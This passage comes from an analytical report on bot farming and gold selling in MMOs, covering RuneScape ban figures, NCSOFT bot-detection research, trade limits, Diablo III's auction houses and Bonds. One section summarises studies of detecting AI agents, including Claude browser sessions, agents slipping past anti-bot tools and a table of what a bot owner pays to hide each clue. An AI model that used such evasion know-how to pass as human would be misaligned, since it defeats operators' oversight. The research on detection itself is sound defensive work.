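| 2023 | 6.9 million | 0.58 million |
| Early 2024, Old School only | 67,000 a week | 0.29 million |
| 2025, both games | 4.4 million | 0.37 million |
| January to May 2026 | 6.2 million | 1.24 million |

Jagex also publishes how much gold it removes, which allows a slightly better test. In early 2024 it was removing about 900 billion gold a week from Old School RuneScape, or 13.4 million for each banned account. In 2025 it removed 26.8 trillion over the year, or 6.2 million for each banned account. The number of bans a week rose by almost a quarter, while the gold removed a week fell by about two fifths. This could be because Jagex began catching bots earlier, before they had collected much, or because owners learned to move their gold out sooner, and the figures can't show which.

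### The change of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Jagex announced in *Player Support is Changing* (2025) that it was shifting its main focus from bots to real-money trading. It admitted that it could not realistically eliminate the trade. By September, according to its *Player Support Roadmap* (2025), Jagex was removing accounts linked to known bot owners in bulk and had made the penalties for buying gold much harsher. In December it added a system for identifying sellers.

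Removing linked accounts together makes the losses harder for their owner to replace. Somebody who runs 50 bots and loses them one at a time can replace each as it goes. If finding one bot leads Jagex to the other 49, the owner loses them all at once, including idle accounts kept as spares.

Punishing buyers was an old idea. An early Jagex notice, *Bots and Real-World Trading Update*, described them as the people "funding the whole problem". But penalties for buyers are still a small part of enforcement. In 2025, Jagex banned 139,000 Old School accounts for real-money trading, including both buyers and sellers, or about 3% of its Old School bans that year.

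In 2026 players began to report that the bots had gone. Notebookcheck's report relies mainly on two YouTubers. SirPugger, who investigates bot farms, found no bots in one area for the first time in 20 years of playing. FlippingOldSchool, who follows the game's markets, noticed a change at the beginning of the year in how Jagex bans bots, with major effects on the economy. Hunting grounds for green dragons and black chinchompas, which had been full of bots, were empty. Jagex keeps its methods secret, so outsiders can't tell which of its measures made the difference.

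The prices are the best independent evidence. Items that bots used to collect in bulk became 40 to 90% more expensive. If players' total spending on an item stayed the same, 29 to 47% less of it was reaching the market. Prices can also rise for other reasons, such as an update that makes an item more useful, and the hat scheme that GamesRadar+ reported showed that traders can push them up on purpose. But such causes are unlikely to have affected many botted items in the same months that their hunting grounds emptied.

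There is good evidence that the number of bots fell sharply in the places people checked, but nobody has counted the whole game. Notebookcheck's article doesn't give the price of gold in dollars, which would show whether sellers were running short of it. Jagex's surveys measure what players want rather than the number of bots. About 7,000 players answered one in December 2024, and 90% said they would dislike it if Jagex did not control botting. Notebookcheck still found simple bots in the areas open to free players. It also reported that some farmers had switched to other methods, while others were inactive but had large reserves of accounts to use when enforcement eases.

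### Why scarcity brings bots back

The higher prices create a problem for Jagex, because every bot it removes makes the remaining ones more profitable. For one bot,

profit = (earnings per day × days before a ban) − cost of a new account

Suppose a new account costs $2 to set up, and a bot earns 20 cents a day and lasts ten days. The bot just breaks even, so nobody has a reason to add another. Jagex then gets better at detection and bans bots after six days. Each bot now loses 80 cents, and owners give up. The goods the bots farmed become scarce and their prices rise by 90%. A bot would now earn 38 cents a day, enough to make a profit even if Jagex still bans it after six days.

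| | Before | Faster bans | After prices rise 90% | When bots stop returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per day | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.38 | $0.33 |
| Days before a ban | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Earnings before a ban | $2.00 | $1.20 | $2.28 | $2.00 |
| Profit | $0.00 | −$0.80 | +$0.28 | $0.00 |

Bots would return until their extra supply had pushed earnings down to 33 cents a day, with prices 67% above where they started. The enforcement has reduced the number of bots, but Jagex has to keep it up. If bans go back to taking ten days, each new bot earns $3.33 before it is banned. The example leaves out honest players, who would also hunt more chinchompas at the higher price. The more they hunt, the fewer bots the market can support.

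The recovery after 2011 fits this account, although the developers' success in adapting their software might explain it even if prices played no part. The same calculation would apply to an AI agent that plays the game for its owner. It would cost more to run than a simple script, so it would have to earn more per day or last longer before a ban.

If penalties for buyers deter enough customers to lower the dollar price of gold by a quarter, the bot in the last column earns 25 cents a day and loses 50 cents over its life. Nothing becomes scarcer in the game, so the next bot doesn't earn more. This is the effect Jagex said it wanted, to reduce both the demand for gold and the value of botting. Penalties for buyers also have limits, because cheaper gold would tempt some buyers back.

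Jagex can also make new accounts more work to set up. In 2017 it proposed requiring players to finish a quest before trapping chinchompas or buying from certain shops. Whether or not it adopted the proposal, chinchompa grounds remained a common place for bots until 2026. Such obstacles also get in the way of honest players. Jagex has considered teleport delays and higher fees in places where bots gather, but when it tried a teleport delay in one set of caves in 2023, ordinary players objected strongly.

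### False bans and appeals

Strict enforcement sometimes punishes innocent players. In early 2024 Jagex said that it had quashed 0.36% of its bans on appeal, and that it had banned only 38 accounts incorrectly so far that year. These figures must measure different things, since 0.36% of 67,000 weekly bans is about 240 a week. Hijacking probably explains the gap. Jagex said in its 2025 figures that when it lifts a ban, the usual reason is that someone other than the owner had broken into the account and used it to cheat, so it may not count the original ban as incorrect.

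For 2025 Jagex reported a false positive rate of less than 1%. If that means 1% of all bans, up to 44,000 bans that year could have been mistaken. The true figure may be much lower, but appeals are not a reliable measure of it, because some innocent players never appeal and some guilty ones do. Bans also come after a random delay, and Mod MMG noted that many players appealed because they were playing normally when the ban arrived, having used a bot some days earlier.

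In the December 2024 survey, 77% of the players who had appealed were unhappy with the experience. In September 2025, Jagex introduced a new process in which a staff member reviews each appeal, explains a refusal in more detail, and allows a second attempt. Players banned for real-money trading get only one review, because Jagex checks those cases before issuing a ban. By December 2025, Jagex had processed 89,000 appeals and upheld most of the bans.

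Jagex has also written that a second member of staff checks every ban before it takes effect. At the 2025 rate, that would be about 12,000 accounts a day, so staff presumably approve them in batches, where one mistake affects many people. According to the RuneScape Wiki, an early fault in Jagex's detection software, BotWatch, wrongly banned about 40,000 accounts, all of which Jagex later unbanned. GamesRadar+'s *MMO community fears PvP bots have formed a "cartel"* describes some players' suspicion that bot owners now deliberately cause false bans by reporting anyone who kills their bots, though nobody has proved it.

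In *An update on recent bans*, Jagex described another bad batch of bans. Its own checks showed that some were wrong, but it could not immediately tell which. After about eight hours, it unbanned every account banned in that period, though it still believed that most had been bots.

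## Lineage, Aion and EverQuest II: how researchers identified bots and gold-farming networks

Unlike Jagex, NCSOFT and Sony Online Entertainment let researchers use their game logs to study bot detection. NCSOFT runs the Korean MMOs Lineage and Aion, and some of its staff co-authored the studies. Sony Online Entertainment ran EverQuest II. Some of the studies looked for accounts that repeated the same actions, and others traced the movement of in-game money.

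### Accounts that repeat themselves

A bot earns most by repeating the best routine it has. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *You Are a Game Bot!*, turned this into a measure called self-similarity. They divided each character's week into five-minute windows and counted how often each type of event occurred in each one, such as killing a monster or picking up an item. If A₁ to Aₙ are the counts for the n types of event, they calculated for each window

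cosine = (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ) ÷ (√n × √(A₁² + A₂² + … + Aₙ²))

The cosine is 1 when every type of event is equally common and falls when a few types dominate. If σ is the standard deviation of a character's cosines over the week, then

self-similarity = 1 − σ ÷ 2

A character who does the same thing in every window scores 1. Here is a toy example with four types of event (kills, items picked up, chat messages and trades) and four windows:

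| Window | Bot's counts | Cosine | Person's counts | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 30, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 20, 20, 0, 0 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 28, 28, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 0, 0, 10, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30, 26, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 29, 30, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 0, 0, 6, 2 | 0.63 |
| Self-similarity | | 1.00 | | 0.91 |

The gap is larger than it looks because the score can't fall below 0.75. Counts can't be negative, so the cosines lie between 0 and 1, which sets that minimum.

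Reducing each window to one number keeps the computation small enough for billions of log entries, but loses information. A player who only fights in one window and only chats in the next scores 0.50 in both, so looks repetitive. Characters who do nothing also score highly. Lee and colleagues therefore added 13 other features, such as playing time, level and number of trades, and fitted a statistical model to all of them.

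The researchers relied on NCSOFT's game masters, staff who can watch a player while invisible, to identify which characters were bots. At least two game masters watched each character, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all the game masters agreed. The results below are the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person, so guessing would give 0.50.

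| Game | Bots tested | People tested | Self-similarity alone | With the other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | 128 | 149 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Aion | 186 | 160 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Blade & Soul | 131 | 129 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

These figures probably overstate the models' performance, because they exclude the cases on which the game masters disagreed, which were also the hardest. It is also unclear how much self-similarity contributed to the final models. In Lineage and Blade & Soul, a higher self-similarity score made the final model *less* likely to classify a character as a bot once the other features were included, presumably because self-similarity overlaps with them.

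The tests also used about as many bots as people, whereas a real game has far more people. Lineage had about 570,000 users a week. If 5% were bots, and a detector caught 90% of the bots and wrongly flagged 1% of the people, it would flag 25,650 bots and 5,415 people. About one in six flagged accounts would therefore belong to people.

NCSOFT used the system in its games for more than two years and banned over 15,000 bot users. The paper doesn't give a rate of mistaken bans. To reduce them, it suggests acting only against accounts that share an internet address with other bots or have paid the company little. The second filter would also protect bot users who have paid more.

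### Bots that the measure missed

A bot can lower its score by varying what it does, but it then earns less game money. Lee and colleagues found that the more repetitive accounts also tended to collect game money more often.

Some bots also escaped detection by playing less. The average bot played for about 160 hours a week, but many on one newly opened server played for less than 10. By the researchers' figures, a month of Lineage cost $25, or about 6 million gold at the usual black-market price, so a bot earning the maximum of 50,000 gold an hour needed 120 hours to pay for its subscription. On the new server, gold sold for at least ten times as much, so 12 hours was enough. The bots that played so little disappeared as the price fell.

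The system was also likely to miss people who played for part of the day and then switched on a bot. An AI agent that takes over a character while its owner sleeps would leave a similar mixture of human and automated play in the logs.

### Gatherers, merchants and bankers

Gold farmers have to bring their gold together before they can sell it, which in most games means giving it to another character for nothing. *What Can Free Money Tell Us on the Virtual Black Market?* (Woo, Kwon and colleagues, 2011) looked for farming networks by searching trade logs for such gifts. *Crime Scene Reconstruction* (Kwon, Mohaisen and colleagues, 2017) developed the idea with three months of logs from one Aion server, beginning in April 2010.

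Researchers found three roles in gold-farming networks. Gatherers hunt monsters and collect materials, then pass items to merchants, who sell them for game money. Both groups pass their money to bankers, who hardly play and sell the money to other players for dollars.

Researchers relied mainly on the share of a character's trades in which one side gave something and got nothing back. They classified a character as a gatherer if this share was above 80% and the character made at least 20 trades a month and sold nothing through the game's official sales agents. For bankers, the share had to be above 95%. Unpaid gifts of items were a poor clue because ordinary players give them to friends. Unpaid transfers of money involved only 9.7% of the characters who traded and made up 1.9% of the trades, but they accounted for 62% of the money that changed hands.

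The rules identified 555 characters in the first month. Kwon and colleagues then added characters who used neighbouring internet addresses and had traded with the group, which raised the total to 2,811. Over all three months they found 3,725 gatherers, 76 bankers and 17 merchants in 49 groups, or about 49 gatherers for every banker.

The paper reports an accuracy of 86.85%, which is the share of flagged characters that were on NCSOFT's ban list. The researchers started from some characters that the company had banned and used their method to find others. It flagged 692, of which 601 were on the list. The other 91 may have been innocent, or farmers whom NCSOFT had missed. The figure doesn't measure how many farmers the method failed to flag.

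*No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2018), a later study of another game, broadly supports these findings. It analysed about 6 million Lineage trades from 2015 and 2016 and compared the results with listings on two websites that sold game goods for real money. Professional sellers typically formed trading networks shaped like stars or chains. In a large star, the central accounts had hundreds of trading partners, while most others had one or two. Over the year, a few large sellers came to dominate the market.

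### Does it help to ban the bankers?

Suppose a group has 50 gatherers, each carrying one day's gold, and a banker holding ten days' gold from all of them. Banning ten gatherers removes one day's gold from each, and the owner replaces them with spare accounts. Banning the banker removes 50 times as much gold and leaves the gatherers with nowhere to deliver their gold until the owner sets up another banker.

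*Dark Gold*, a 2010 paper by Keegan, Ahmad and colleagues, tested part of this argument by simulating the deletion of accounts from the trading network of known EverQuest II farmers, starting with the best-connected. According to results quoted in Boing Boing's *Similarities between gold farming networks and drug dealing networks* (2010), deleting fewer than 1% of the accounts did little, but deleting about 5% left less than half of the accounts in the largest connected group and about half with no trading partners. A network of real drug traffickers broke up in much the same way. When the researchers included the other players who had traded with the farmers, the EverQuest II network was about ten times less sensitive to deletions.

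Gold farmers in Aion responded to bans, which simulated farmers can't do. Kwon and colleagues studied ten waves of bans that NCSOFT carried out in 12 weeks. NCSOFT usually banned over 2,000 farming characters a week, while the farming groups created only about 100 new ones. The groups still recovered quickly, apparently by using stolen accounts and accounts they had registered in advance. They also changed how they traded and where they kept their money.

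NCSOFT later began banning only bankers. According to Kwon and colleagues, it then banned far fewer characters and confiscated much more money. That is encouraging, but they give no figures for the change, and NCSOFT did not keep the old policy on any server for comparison. A proper test would also measure whether the groups sold less gold afterwards, since an owner who expects to lose bankers can spread the money among more of them. Removing linked accounts, as Jagex did, avoids the choice between bankers and gatherers but requires finding the whole group.

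Middlemen who aren't on any ban list make gold-farming networks harder to identify. In *Trust Amongst Rogues?*, Ahmad, Keegan and colleagues (2011) studied which EverQuest II players let one another into their virtual houses. Their data covered 12,667 accounts on one server, of which Sony had banned 151 for gold farming. On average, a farmer exchanged permissions with 1.82 other players, of whom 0.29 were known farmers. The researchers called the farmers' other contacts "affiliates" and found that affiliates had more connections than other players, which suggested they were trusted go-betweens.

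That result follows partly from how they defined the groups. Anyone who exchanged permissions with a farmer counted as an affiliate, so farmers could not have links to "non-affiliates". Players with many links are also more likely to have one to a farmer by chance. Some affiliates may have been undetected farmers and others just sociable, so banning people for their contacts would be risky.

### Cheating among friends

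Ordinary players use bots too, and they may learn to do so from one another. In *The Contagion of Malicious Behaviors in Online Games*, Woo, Kang and Kim (2013) used data from Aion to investigate whether players were more likely to start cheating after their friends had. A later study led by Woo, *Contagion of Cheating Behaviors in Online Social Networks* (2018), concluded that bot use did spread between players who interacted. The proposed explanation is that players see their friends do well by cheating and copy them.

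It is hard to prove that one friend influenced another to cheat. People who are willing to cheat may become friends because they play in similar ways, or two friends may both have seen the same advertisement for a bot. In a game, the two "friends" may also be one person's main and alternate accounts. If influence is the main cause, banning a cheater early should also prevent some of that player's friends from starting. Otherwise, the ban should make little difference to them.

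### Detecting players driven by AI models

*Understand Watchdogs* (2020) concluded that bot detection had reached its goal in the games industry. It cited a system called NGUARD with more than 97% precision, meaning that more than 97% of the accounts it flagged were bots. Such figures describe how well a system recognised the scripts of its time, and they may not hold for an AI model, which can choose a different route each day and answer when somebody talks to it.

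More recent work on MMOs still looks for bots that behave alike. *Human-AI Collaborative Bot Detection in MMORPGs* (Son and Kim, 2025) uses data from three mobile games with about 200,000 daily players each. Its system records how long a character takes to reach each level and looks for groups of at least three with nearly identical histories. GPT-4o then reviews each group and removes characters that don't seem to belong, which shortened the daily lists of suspects by a third to a half. The remaining characters had more similar login patterns, a sign that the same people controlled them. But the researchers had no independent list of bots, so they couldn't calculate an error rate.

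The 2026 studies of detecting AI agents come from outside MMOs. For *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's model Claude used a web browser. Three detectors trained to separate people from ordinary bots misclassified 30 to 39% of these sessions as human. When the researchers added "AI agent" as a third category, their detectors identified every agent session, even when the agent replayed cursor movements recorded from real people.

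The detectors were picking up the software that sent Claude's commands, not anything about how Claude thinks. That software, Playwright, doesn't produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does, and an agent that used a different program might not leave this trace. The perfect score may also partly reflect the different tasks, because the people were solving CAPTCHAs while Claude filled in forms and read pages. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, 2026) tested six web agents and found that some got past every anti-bot tool in the study. Combining clues from the network connection and the browser still distinguished all six from people, and attempts at disguise often made the agents easier to spot.

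Other players may notice things that software misses, though results vary. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle school pupils playing a live social deduction game reached 86.7% on F1, a score that penalises both missed and false identifications. The best AI detector reached 68.4%, barely above the 65.1% for always answering "human", but it was GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), 12 chess players picked out one AI player in only 39% of trials, below the 50% expected from guessing. They caught another version in 72%, often because its moves seemed too consistent.

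An MMO's operator can also use clues from an account's purpose rather than from the software playing it. Clues from purpose are harder to hide because hiding them costs the owner money.

| Clue | Why it arises | What it costs to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Missing mouse movements | The software that sends the commands | Little, with different software |
| Identical levelling histories | Many accounts follow one script | Little, if an AI model varies the route |
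| Repeated actions | One routine earns the most | Some earnings |
| Very long hours | More hours bring in more gold | Earnings, or the price of more accounts |
| Gold flowing to a few accounts | The owner has to collect it to sell it | Fees, delays and a less efficient group |

*Show Me Your Account* (2019) argues that a bot's financial record in Aion identifies it even if it otherwise behaves like a normal player. Farmers can still disguise how they move gold. A gatherer who made a single sale through an official agent would no longer fit Kwon and colleagues' rule, and a banker could sell gatherers worthless items at extremely high prices so that the transfers looked like purchases. The banker would still receive the gold, but the game's operator would have to compare prices as well as look for gifts.

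Operators can also trace money to find groups that hire people to play like bots, which Kwon and colleagues found difficult to detect from behaviour. Because this method doesn't depend on who or what is playing, it can't show whether a player is an AI model. There is also no banker to find if somebody uses an agent to make their own character rich and never sells the gold.

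## Trade limits, Diablo III's auction house and official currency sales

A gold farmer whose bots go undetected still has to find a buyer and deliver the gold. Jagex, CCP and Blizzard (the developer of Diablo III and World of Warcraft) have each changed a game's rules to interfere with one of those steps, so that farming would be less profitable even for farmers who weren't caught.

### RuneScape without large gifts, 2007 to 2011

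Jagex's *Rune Essence adjustment* explains why bans alone were not working. Farmers on throwaway accounts gathered a raw material called rune essence, turned it into gold and sold the gold for real money. Jagex could trace the gold and ban the buyer, but the seller had already been paid.

In December 2007 Jagex instead began restricting the delivery of purchased gold. Under Jagex's *Trade and Drop Changes*, a player could gain or lose at most 3,000 gold through trades in 15 minutes. The limit applied immediately to certain accounts, mostly new ones, and to everybody from January 2008. Jagex's *Unbalanced Trade Removal* then raised it for paying members who had completed many quests. Each quest point above 50 added 180 gold, up to a limit of 30,000 gold at 200 points. The lower of the two players' limits applied to any trade.

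At 3,000 gold every 15 minutes, delivering 10 million gold would take about 35 days of continuous trading. Splitting the job among many sellers' accounts wouldn't make it faster, because the amount the customer could gain was also limited.

Sellers could also deliver gold without a trade. They could drop it on the ground, lose a duel on purpose, or let the customer defeat them in the Wilderness, where players killed one another for their possessions. Jagex hid valuable dropped items from other players and capped the stakes in duels. It also put a dead player's belongings under a gravestone where nobody else could take them, which ended the old kind of Wilderness combat. Players could still fight for loot in a new area called Bounty Hunter.

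The trade limits also hurt honest players, who could no longer give a friend an expensive present. Wilderness Guardians Wiki's *Save The Wilderness Rally* describes severe harm to the clans that fought in the Wilderness, one of which organised a protest on the day of the update. In *Does trading suck?*, Koster argued that the whole reason to make a massively multiplayer game about fighting monsters is that players can help each other.

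A ban on one-sided trades is also hard to define. In *Digging more into RMT*, Koster discussed a suggestion that games need only stop people trading "nothing" for large amounts of gold, and pointed out that each of those terms would need a careful definition. Jagex needed an official value for every item, as CCP did for its loyalty points, and some items had official values that nobody would pay. Players used this "junk" to make up the difference in trades that would otherwise have been too unequal to be allowed. In Jagex's *Wilderness and Real-World Trading Q&A*, its co-founder Andrew Gower was happy with the practice and denied that it allowed real-money trading. That seems a little optimistic, since a gold seller's customer could presumably have gathered junk officially worth a million and swapped it for a million in gold.

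### What happened when the limits came and went

Within days of the December update, Jagex's *A Word About Our Updates* reported a "dramatic reduction" in the number of gold sellers and other rule-breakers. About a year later, Gower wrote that botting, real-money trading and credit card fraud were at some of their lowest levels ever, though some of the trade survived. He gave no counts, and was defending a very unpopular decision.

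The effect on subscriptions is better documented. MCV's *IP profile* gives RuneScape 500,000 subscribers in 2005 and 850,000 in 2006, and *Q&A* (Dobson, 2007) reported that it had reached a million by May 2007. It still had about a million when *Free doesn't work?* (Lovell, 2010) reviewed Jagex's accounts. Revenue was £38.4 million in the year to March 2009 and grew by about 8% the following year, after adjusting for a change in accounting (Lovell, 2011, *Jagex continues to profit from Free*).

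So the rapid growth in subscribers stopped, but their number did not collapse. Mod MMG, Jagex's chief executive, wrote in *Mod MMG on RuneScape Micro-Payments* in 2012 that the company had lost "millions of players" and tens of millions of dollars through its measures against bots and gold farming. Subscriptions could have held up despite such losses, because nine in ten players used the free game and many of the lost "players" may have been bots. At $5 a month, 150,000 subscribers who never joined would have cost Jagex $27 million over three years. But Mod MMG's estimate may include the effects of the mass ban of 2011, and RuneScape might have stopped growing anyway.

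On December 24, 2010, Jagex opened a vote on restoring free trade and the old Wilderness. Players cast over 1.2 million votes, more than 91% in favour, according to Jagex's *RuneScape Wilderness and Free Trade to return on February 1st* (2011). Gold farmers had many accounts and stood to gain from free trade, but they would have had to cast almost a million of those votes to change the result.

That October, Jagex admitted that it was losing to the bots and called the botting an "inevitable" result of the decision to bring back free trade.

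Gold selling therefore fell when Jagex restricted trade and rose when it lifted the restriction. The reversal makes the evidence much stronger, because a single change could easily have coincided with something else. But the evidence still comes almost entirely from Jagex, which published no comparable bot counts for the years of the limits, so outsiders cannot tell how large the effect was. Bot software and detection also changed in those years. The 2011 admission is the more convincing part of the evidence, because Jagex had little to gain from telling players that the policy they had voted for was going badly.

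In November 2011 Jagex brought back a narrower limit. New free accounts could give away only 25,000 coins a day, less than a tenth of what the 2008 rule would have allowed over 24 hours, but they could receive any amount, so an honest newcomer could still accept a gift from a rich friend. Jagex lifted the limit permanently once an account had paid for membership. A gold farmer therefore had to pay for a subscription or wait 400 days to move 10 million coins. Bot volumes still recovered within a year of the mass ban, so the limit cannot have been enough by itself.

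### Diablo III's auction houses

Blizzard tried nearly the opposite in Diablo III, an online game released in May 2012 in which players kill monsters to find better equipment. Players could sell that equipment in two official auction houses, one for gold and one for real money. Players of Diablo II had been trading with outside companies, and fraud was common.

Biessener (2013), in *Diablo III Director Admits Auction House Mistakes*, reported a talk in which Jay Wilson, the game's director until that January, said that the auction houses had reduced fraud and effectively ended the grey market, but had "really hurt the game". He said that almost every player used one of them, nearly half did so regularly, and the gold auction house did more damage than the real-money one because more people used it.

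Suppose a sword turns up once in 1,000 hours of play. A million people playing an hour a day will find 1,000 of those swords daily, and many finders will have no use for one. A player might then buy the sword with gold collected in 20 hours. Hunting for it would be a waste of time, even though the game is about hunting for swords.

Official trading didn't get rid of bots either. PC Gamer's *Diablo 3 account bans issued to "several thousand" players using bots* describes a round of bans issued while the auction houses were open. Bot owners could now use Blizzard's own auction houses to sell the items their bots found.

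The real-money auction house also turned a programming error into a way to make dollars. On May 7, 2013, a patch raised the size of the stacks in which players sold gold from 1 million to 10 million. Game Developer's *Diablo III economy broken by an integer overflow bug* explains what went wrong. Sellers could ask no more than $250 in one auction, so at 39 cents a stack they had been able to list about 641 million gold. With the larger stacks they could list 6.4 billion. But the program evidently kept the amount in a 32-bit number, which starts again from zero when it reaches 4,294,967,296. If a player listed 6 billion gold, the game recorded

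6,000,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = 1,705,032,704

and took only that much from the player. When the player cancelled the auction, the game refunded all 6 billion, for a profit of about 4.3 billion gold each time. Blizzard had added the larger stacks at the last minute, after volunteers had finished testing the rest of the patch.

According to Engadget's *Diablo 3 patch 1.08 has gold duplication bug, Blizzard working on fix* (2013), players reportedly duplicated trillions of gold and spent some of it on valuable items, which drove up prices. Production director John Hight said in a statement, reproduced in BlizzPro's *Diablo 3 Auction House Fixed, Banned Accounts, and Proceeds to Charity*, that only 415 players had used the bug for personal gain, partly because it took billions of gold to start with. He said Blizzard had banned those players or reset their accounts, and had recovered more than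 85% of the extra gold. If the players had created one trillion gold, up to 150 billion had still not been recovered.

Blizzard could have restored the whole game to its state before the patch, but every honest player in the Americas would have lost the progress they had made since. It traced the gold instead, which kept the auction houses closed for about five days, according to Kotaku's *Real Money Profit From Diablo's Fake Money Exploit*. Because the sales had gone through its own auction house, Blizzard could also intercept the exploiters' real-money proceeds, which it gave to charity.

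### Binding the loot

Blizzard closed both auction houses on March 18, 2014. Its stated reason, which Hight gave in *Diablo® III Auction House Update*, was that they undermined the core of the game, which was to "kill monsters to get cool loot". Blizzard did not cite the bug or the bots as the reason.

Blizzard also greatly expanded binding, which stops players from passing an item on. It had already bound some crafting materials and crafted equipment. The 2014 expansion, Reaper of Souls, bound gold, gems and all the best equipment to the account of the player who found them, according to DiabloWiki. Players could still give a legendary item to anyone who had been in the same game when it dropped, but only within two hours. The designer Travis Day, in an interview copied in the forum thread *Diablo 2 vs Diablo 3*, said the restrictions were meant to make players feel good about earning their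 items. The restrictions also let the designers make those items as extravagant as they liked.

The rule left almost no trade, but it closed the usual route for gold farming because sellers could no longer deliver gold to buyers. Bots still remained. PC Invasion's *Diablo 3 community posts open letter to Blizzard regarding botting* reported players' complaints after the auction houses had closed, and Ten Ton Hammer's *Blizzard bans Diablo 3 cheaters and cleans up the leaderboard* described bans that removed cheaters from the public rankings. Blizzard Watch (2019) reported that another round of botting bans in December 2019 removed one of the top entries.

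Characters grow stronger the more they are played, so a bot could help its owner climb the rankings without selling anything. Blizzard had removed bot owners' customers, but some players wanted the power and status for themselves. Similarly, an AI agent trained to collect coins has no customers, and binding the coins to its account would not reduce its reward for collecting them.

### How a token competes with a gold seller

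On September 25, 2013, Jagex added a token called a Bond to RuneScape, similar to EVE Online's PLEX. According to *An Important Message from Mod MMG* (Mod MMG, 2013), a Bond cost $5 and was worth 14 days' membership. The buyer could sell it to another player for gold, but anyone who wanted to resell it after that had to pay a tax of 10% of its market value. Blizzard added the similar WoW Token to World of Warcraft in 2015, but players can sell each one only once.

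At launch, a Bond sold for roughly 6 to 6.6 million gold, according to a player in the forum thread *Runescape buy ingame membership with your game gold*. Suppose Ann buys a Bond for $5 and sells it to Ben for 6 million gold. Ann gets the gold, Ben gets two weeks of membership, Jagex gets $5, and the total amount of gold in the game stays the same.

Suppose an illicit seller offers Ann the same 6 million for $3.60. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance of a ban and values her account at $20, her expected loss from a ban is $2.

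| Ann's choices for 6 million gold | Price | Cost of the risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Bond | $5.00 | $0.00 | $5.00 |
| Illicit seller, at first | $3.60 | $2.00 | $5.60 |
| Illicit seller, after a price cut | $2.90 | $2.00 | $4.90 |

Ann might have paid the $3.60 without Bonds, but now the seller has to charge less than $3.00, so every bot in the farm earns at least a sixth less. This is why Mod Pips, in *Bonds*, could argue that Bonds didn't need to match black-market prices to hurt the sellers. But the effect depends on Ann's fear of a ban. A buyer who expects to avoid one will still prefer to pay $3.60, so tokens and penalties for buyers reinforce each other.

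Legal sales also make the game worse for players who dislike seeing others buy success. A Jagex spokesman told GamesRadar's *All that glitters* in 2009 that most players would resent a "two-tier community where money triumphs over hard work". Bonds let players with money buy their way into the upper tier legally, but also let people without money earn membership by playing. Over 10,000 free players did so in the first week.

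### Did Bonds reduce gold farming?

One week after Bonds launched, Mod Pips reported that the wealth farmers brought into the game had fallen by 81%, the number of real-money trades by 61%, and the amount of wealth in those trades by 63%. But Jagex had improved its tool for analysing trades in the same week and had just banned tens of thousands of accounts for using unauthorised software, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the decline Bonds caused. The figures also cover only one week, in which farmers may have been waiting to see what happened.

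The 81% figure reappeared in a press release a month later and in Engadget's *How RMT is changing RuneScape's economy for the better* (2014), a year after the launch. By then players had bought about 2.3 million Bonds, worth roughly $11.5 million at the original price, and had redeemed more than 80% of them for membership. Jagex therefore had a financial interest in Bonds succeeding, as well as a reason to want fewer farmers. Mod MMG later wrote that suspicious activity had stayed at record lows in the main game, but credited constant updates to Jagex's detection software as well as Bonds.

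Illicit gold sellers survived in Old School RuneScape. Jagex had predicted in its *Permanent F2P Discussion* that Bonds would reduce bots and real-money trading there too. *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy* (Hogan-Hennessy, Xenopoulos and Silva, 2022) followed seven popular illicit sellers through 2021 and 2022, years after Old School players could first buy Bonds. The sellers charged about 49.5 cents per million gold on average, and the price hardly moved. The paper gives two figures for gold bought through Bonds, $1.45 and $4.17 per million, and even the lower one is almost three times the illicit price.

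That gap partly fits the example, since buyers evidently wanted a large discount for the risk. But farmers could still make money at a third of the official price, so undercutting them hadn't driven them out. We can't tell from prices how much gold they sold. Bonds may have taken most of their customers and left a smaller trade at a stable price, or Bonds may have had little lasting effect.

Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues also studied the effect of a 1% tax that Jagex introduced on most market sales in December 2021. The farmers, who sell huge quantities of goods to obtain their gold, did not noticeably change what they charged for it. But a change would have been hard to detect, because passing on the whole tax would have added only about half a cent to the price of a million gold, while sellers' prices ranged from 45 to 58 cents.

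Bonds can even help a farmer, because a bot can buy its own membership with the gold it collects. During the period the paper covers, a Bond cost $6.99, or about 4.8 million gold at $1.45 per million. A farmer who sold that much gold illicitly would have received only $2.39. Using the gold to buy a Bond in the game therefore gave the farmer membership for about a third of the price, without a credit card that Jagex could trace.

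## Player-run banks in EVE Online and Second Life: fraud and collapse

A player who buys a Bond relies on Jagex to deliver it, but players of EVE Online and Second Life have handed large sums to one another on only a promise of interest. Some of the player-run banks paid that interest for months or years before their operators stole the deposits or the banks ran out of money. Depositors mostly judged a bank by whether it had paid so far, which is only a proxy for whether it will keep paying. An operator can deliberately build a good payment record.

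### When it pays to run off with the deposits

Suppose that an operator earns h a month by running a bank honestly, and that each month there is a chance q that the business will end anyway, perhaps because the operator gets bored. The expected income from staying honest is then h ÷ q. If the operator holds deposits D and nobody can punish a theft, stealing them pays once

D > h ÷ q

If running a bank honestly earns its operator 2 billion ISK a month, and the bank has a 5% chance of ending each month, honesty is worth 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 billion ISK. An operator who cares only about money would therefore steal deposits of 200 billion but not 10 billion. Theft becomes more tempting as satisfied customers bring in friends, because the new deposits increase the amount the operator could steal.

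Growth usually raises the operator's income too, but it may not make honesty more profitable than theft. If the operator earns 1% of deposits each month, staying honest is worth 0.01D ÷ 0.05, or a fifth of the deposits, however big the bank gets. The operator's only financial reason to wait is that there will be more to steal later. The formula leaves out guilt, friendship and damage to the operator's reputation, though an alt created for the theft has little reputation to lose.

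### EVE Intergalactic Bank, 2006

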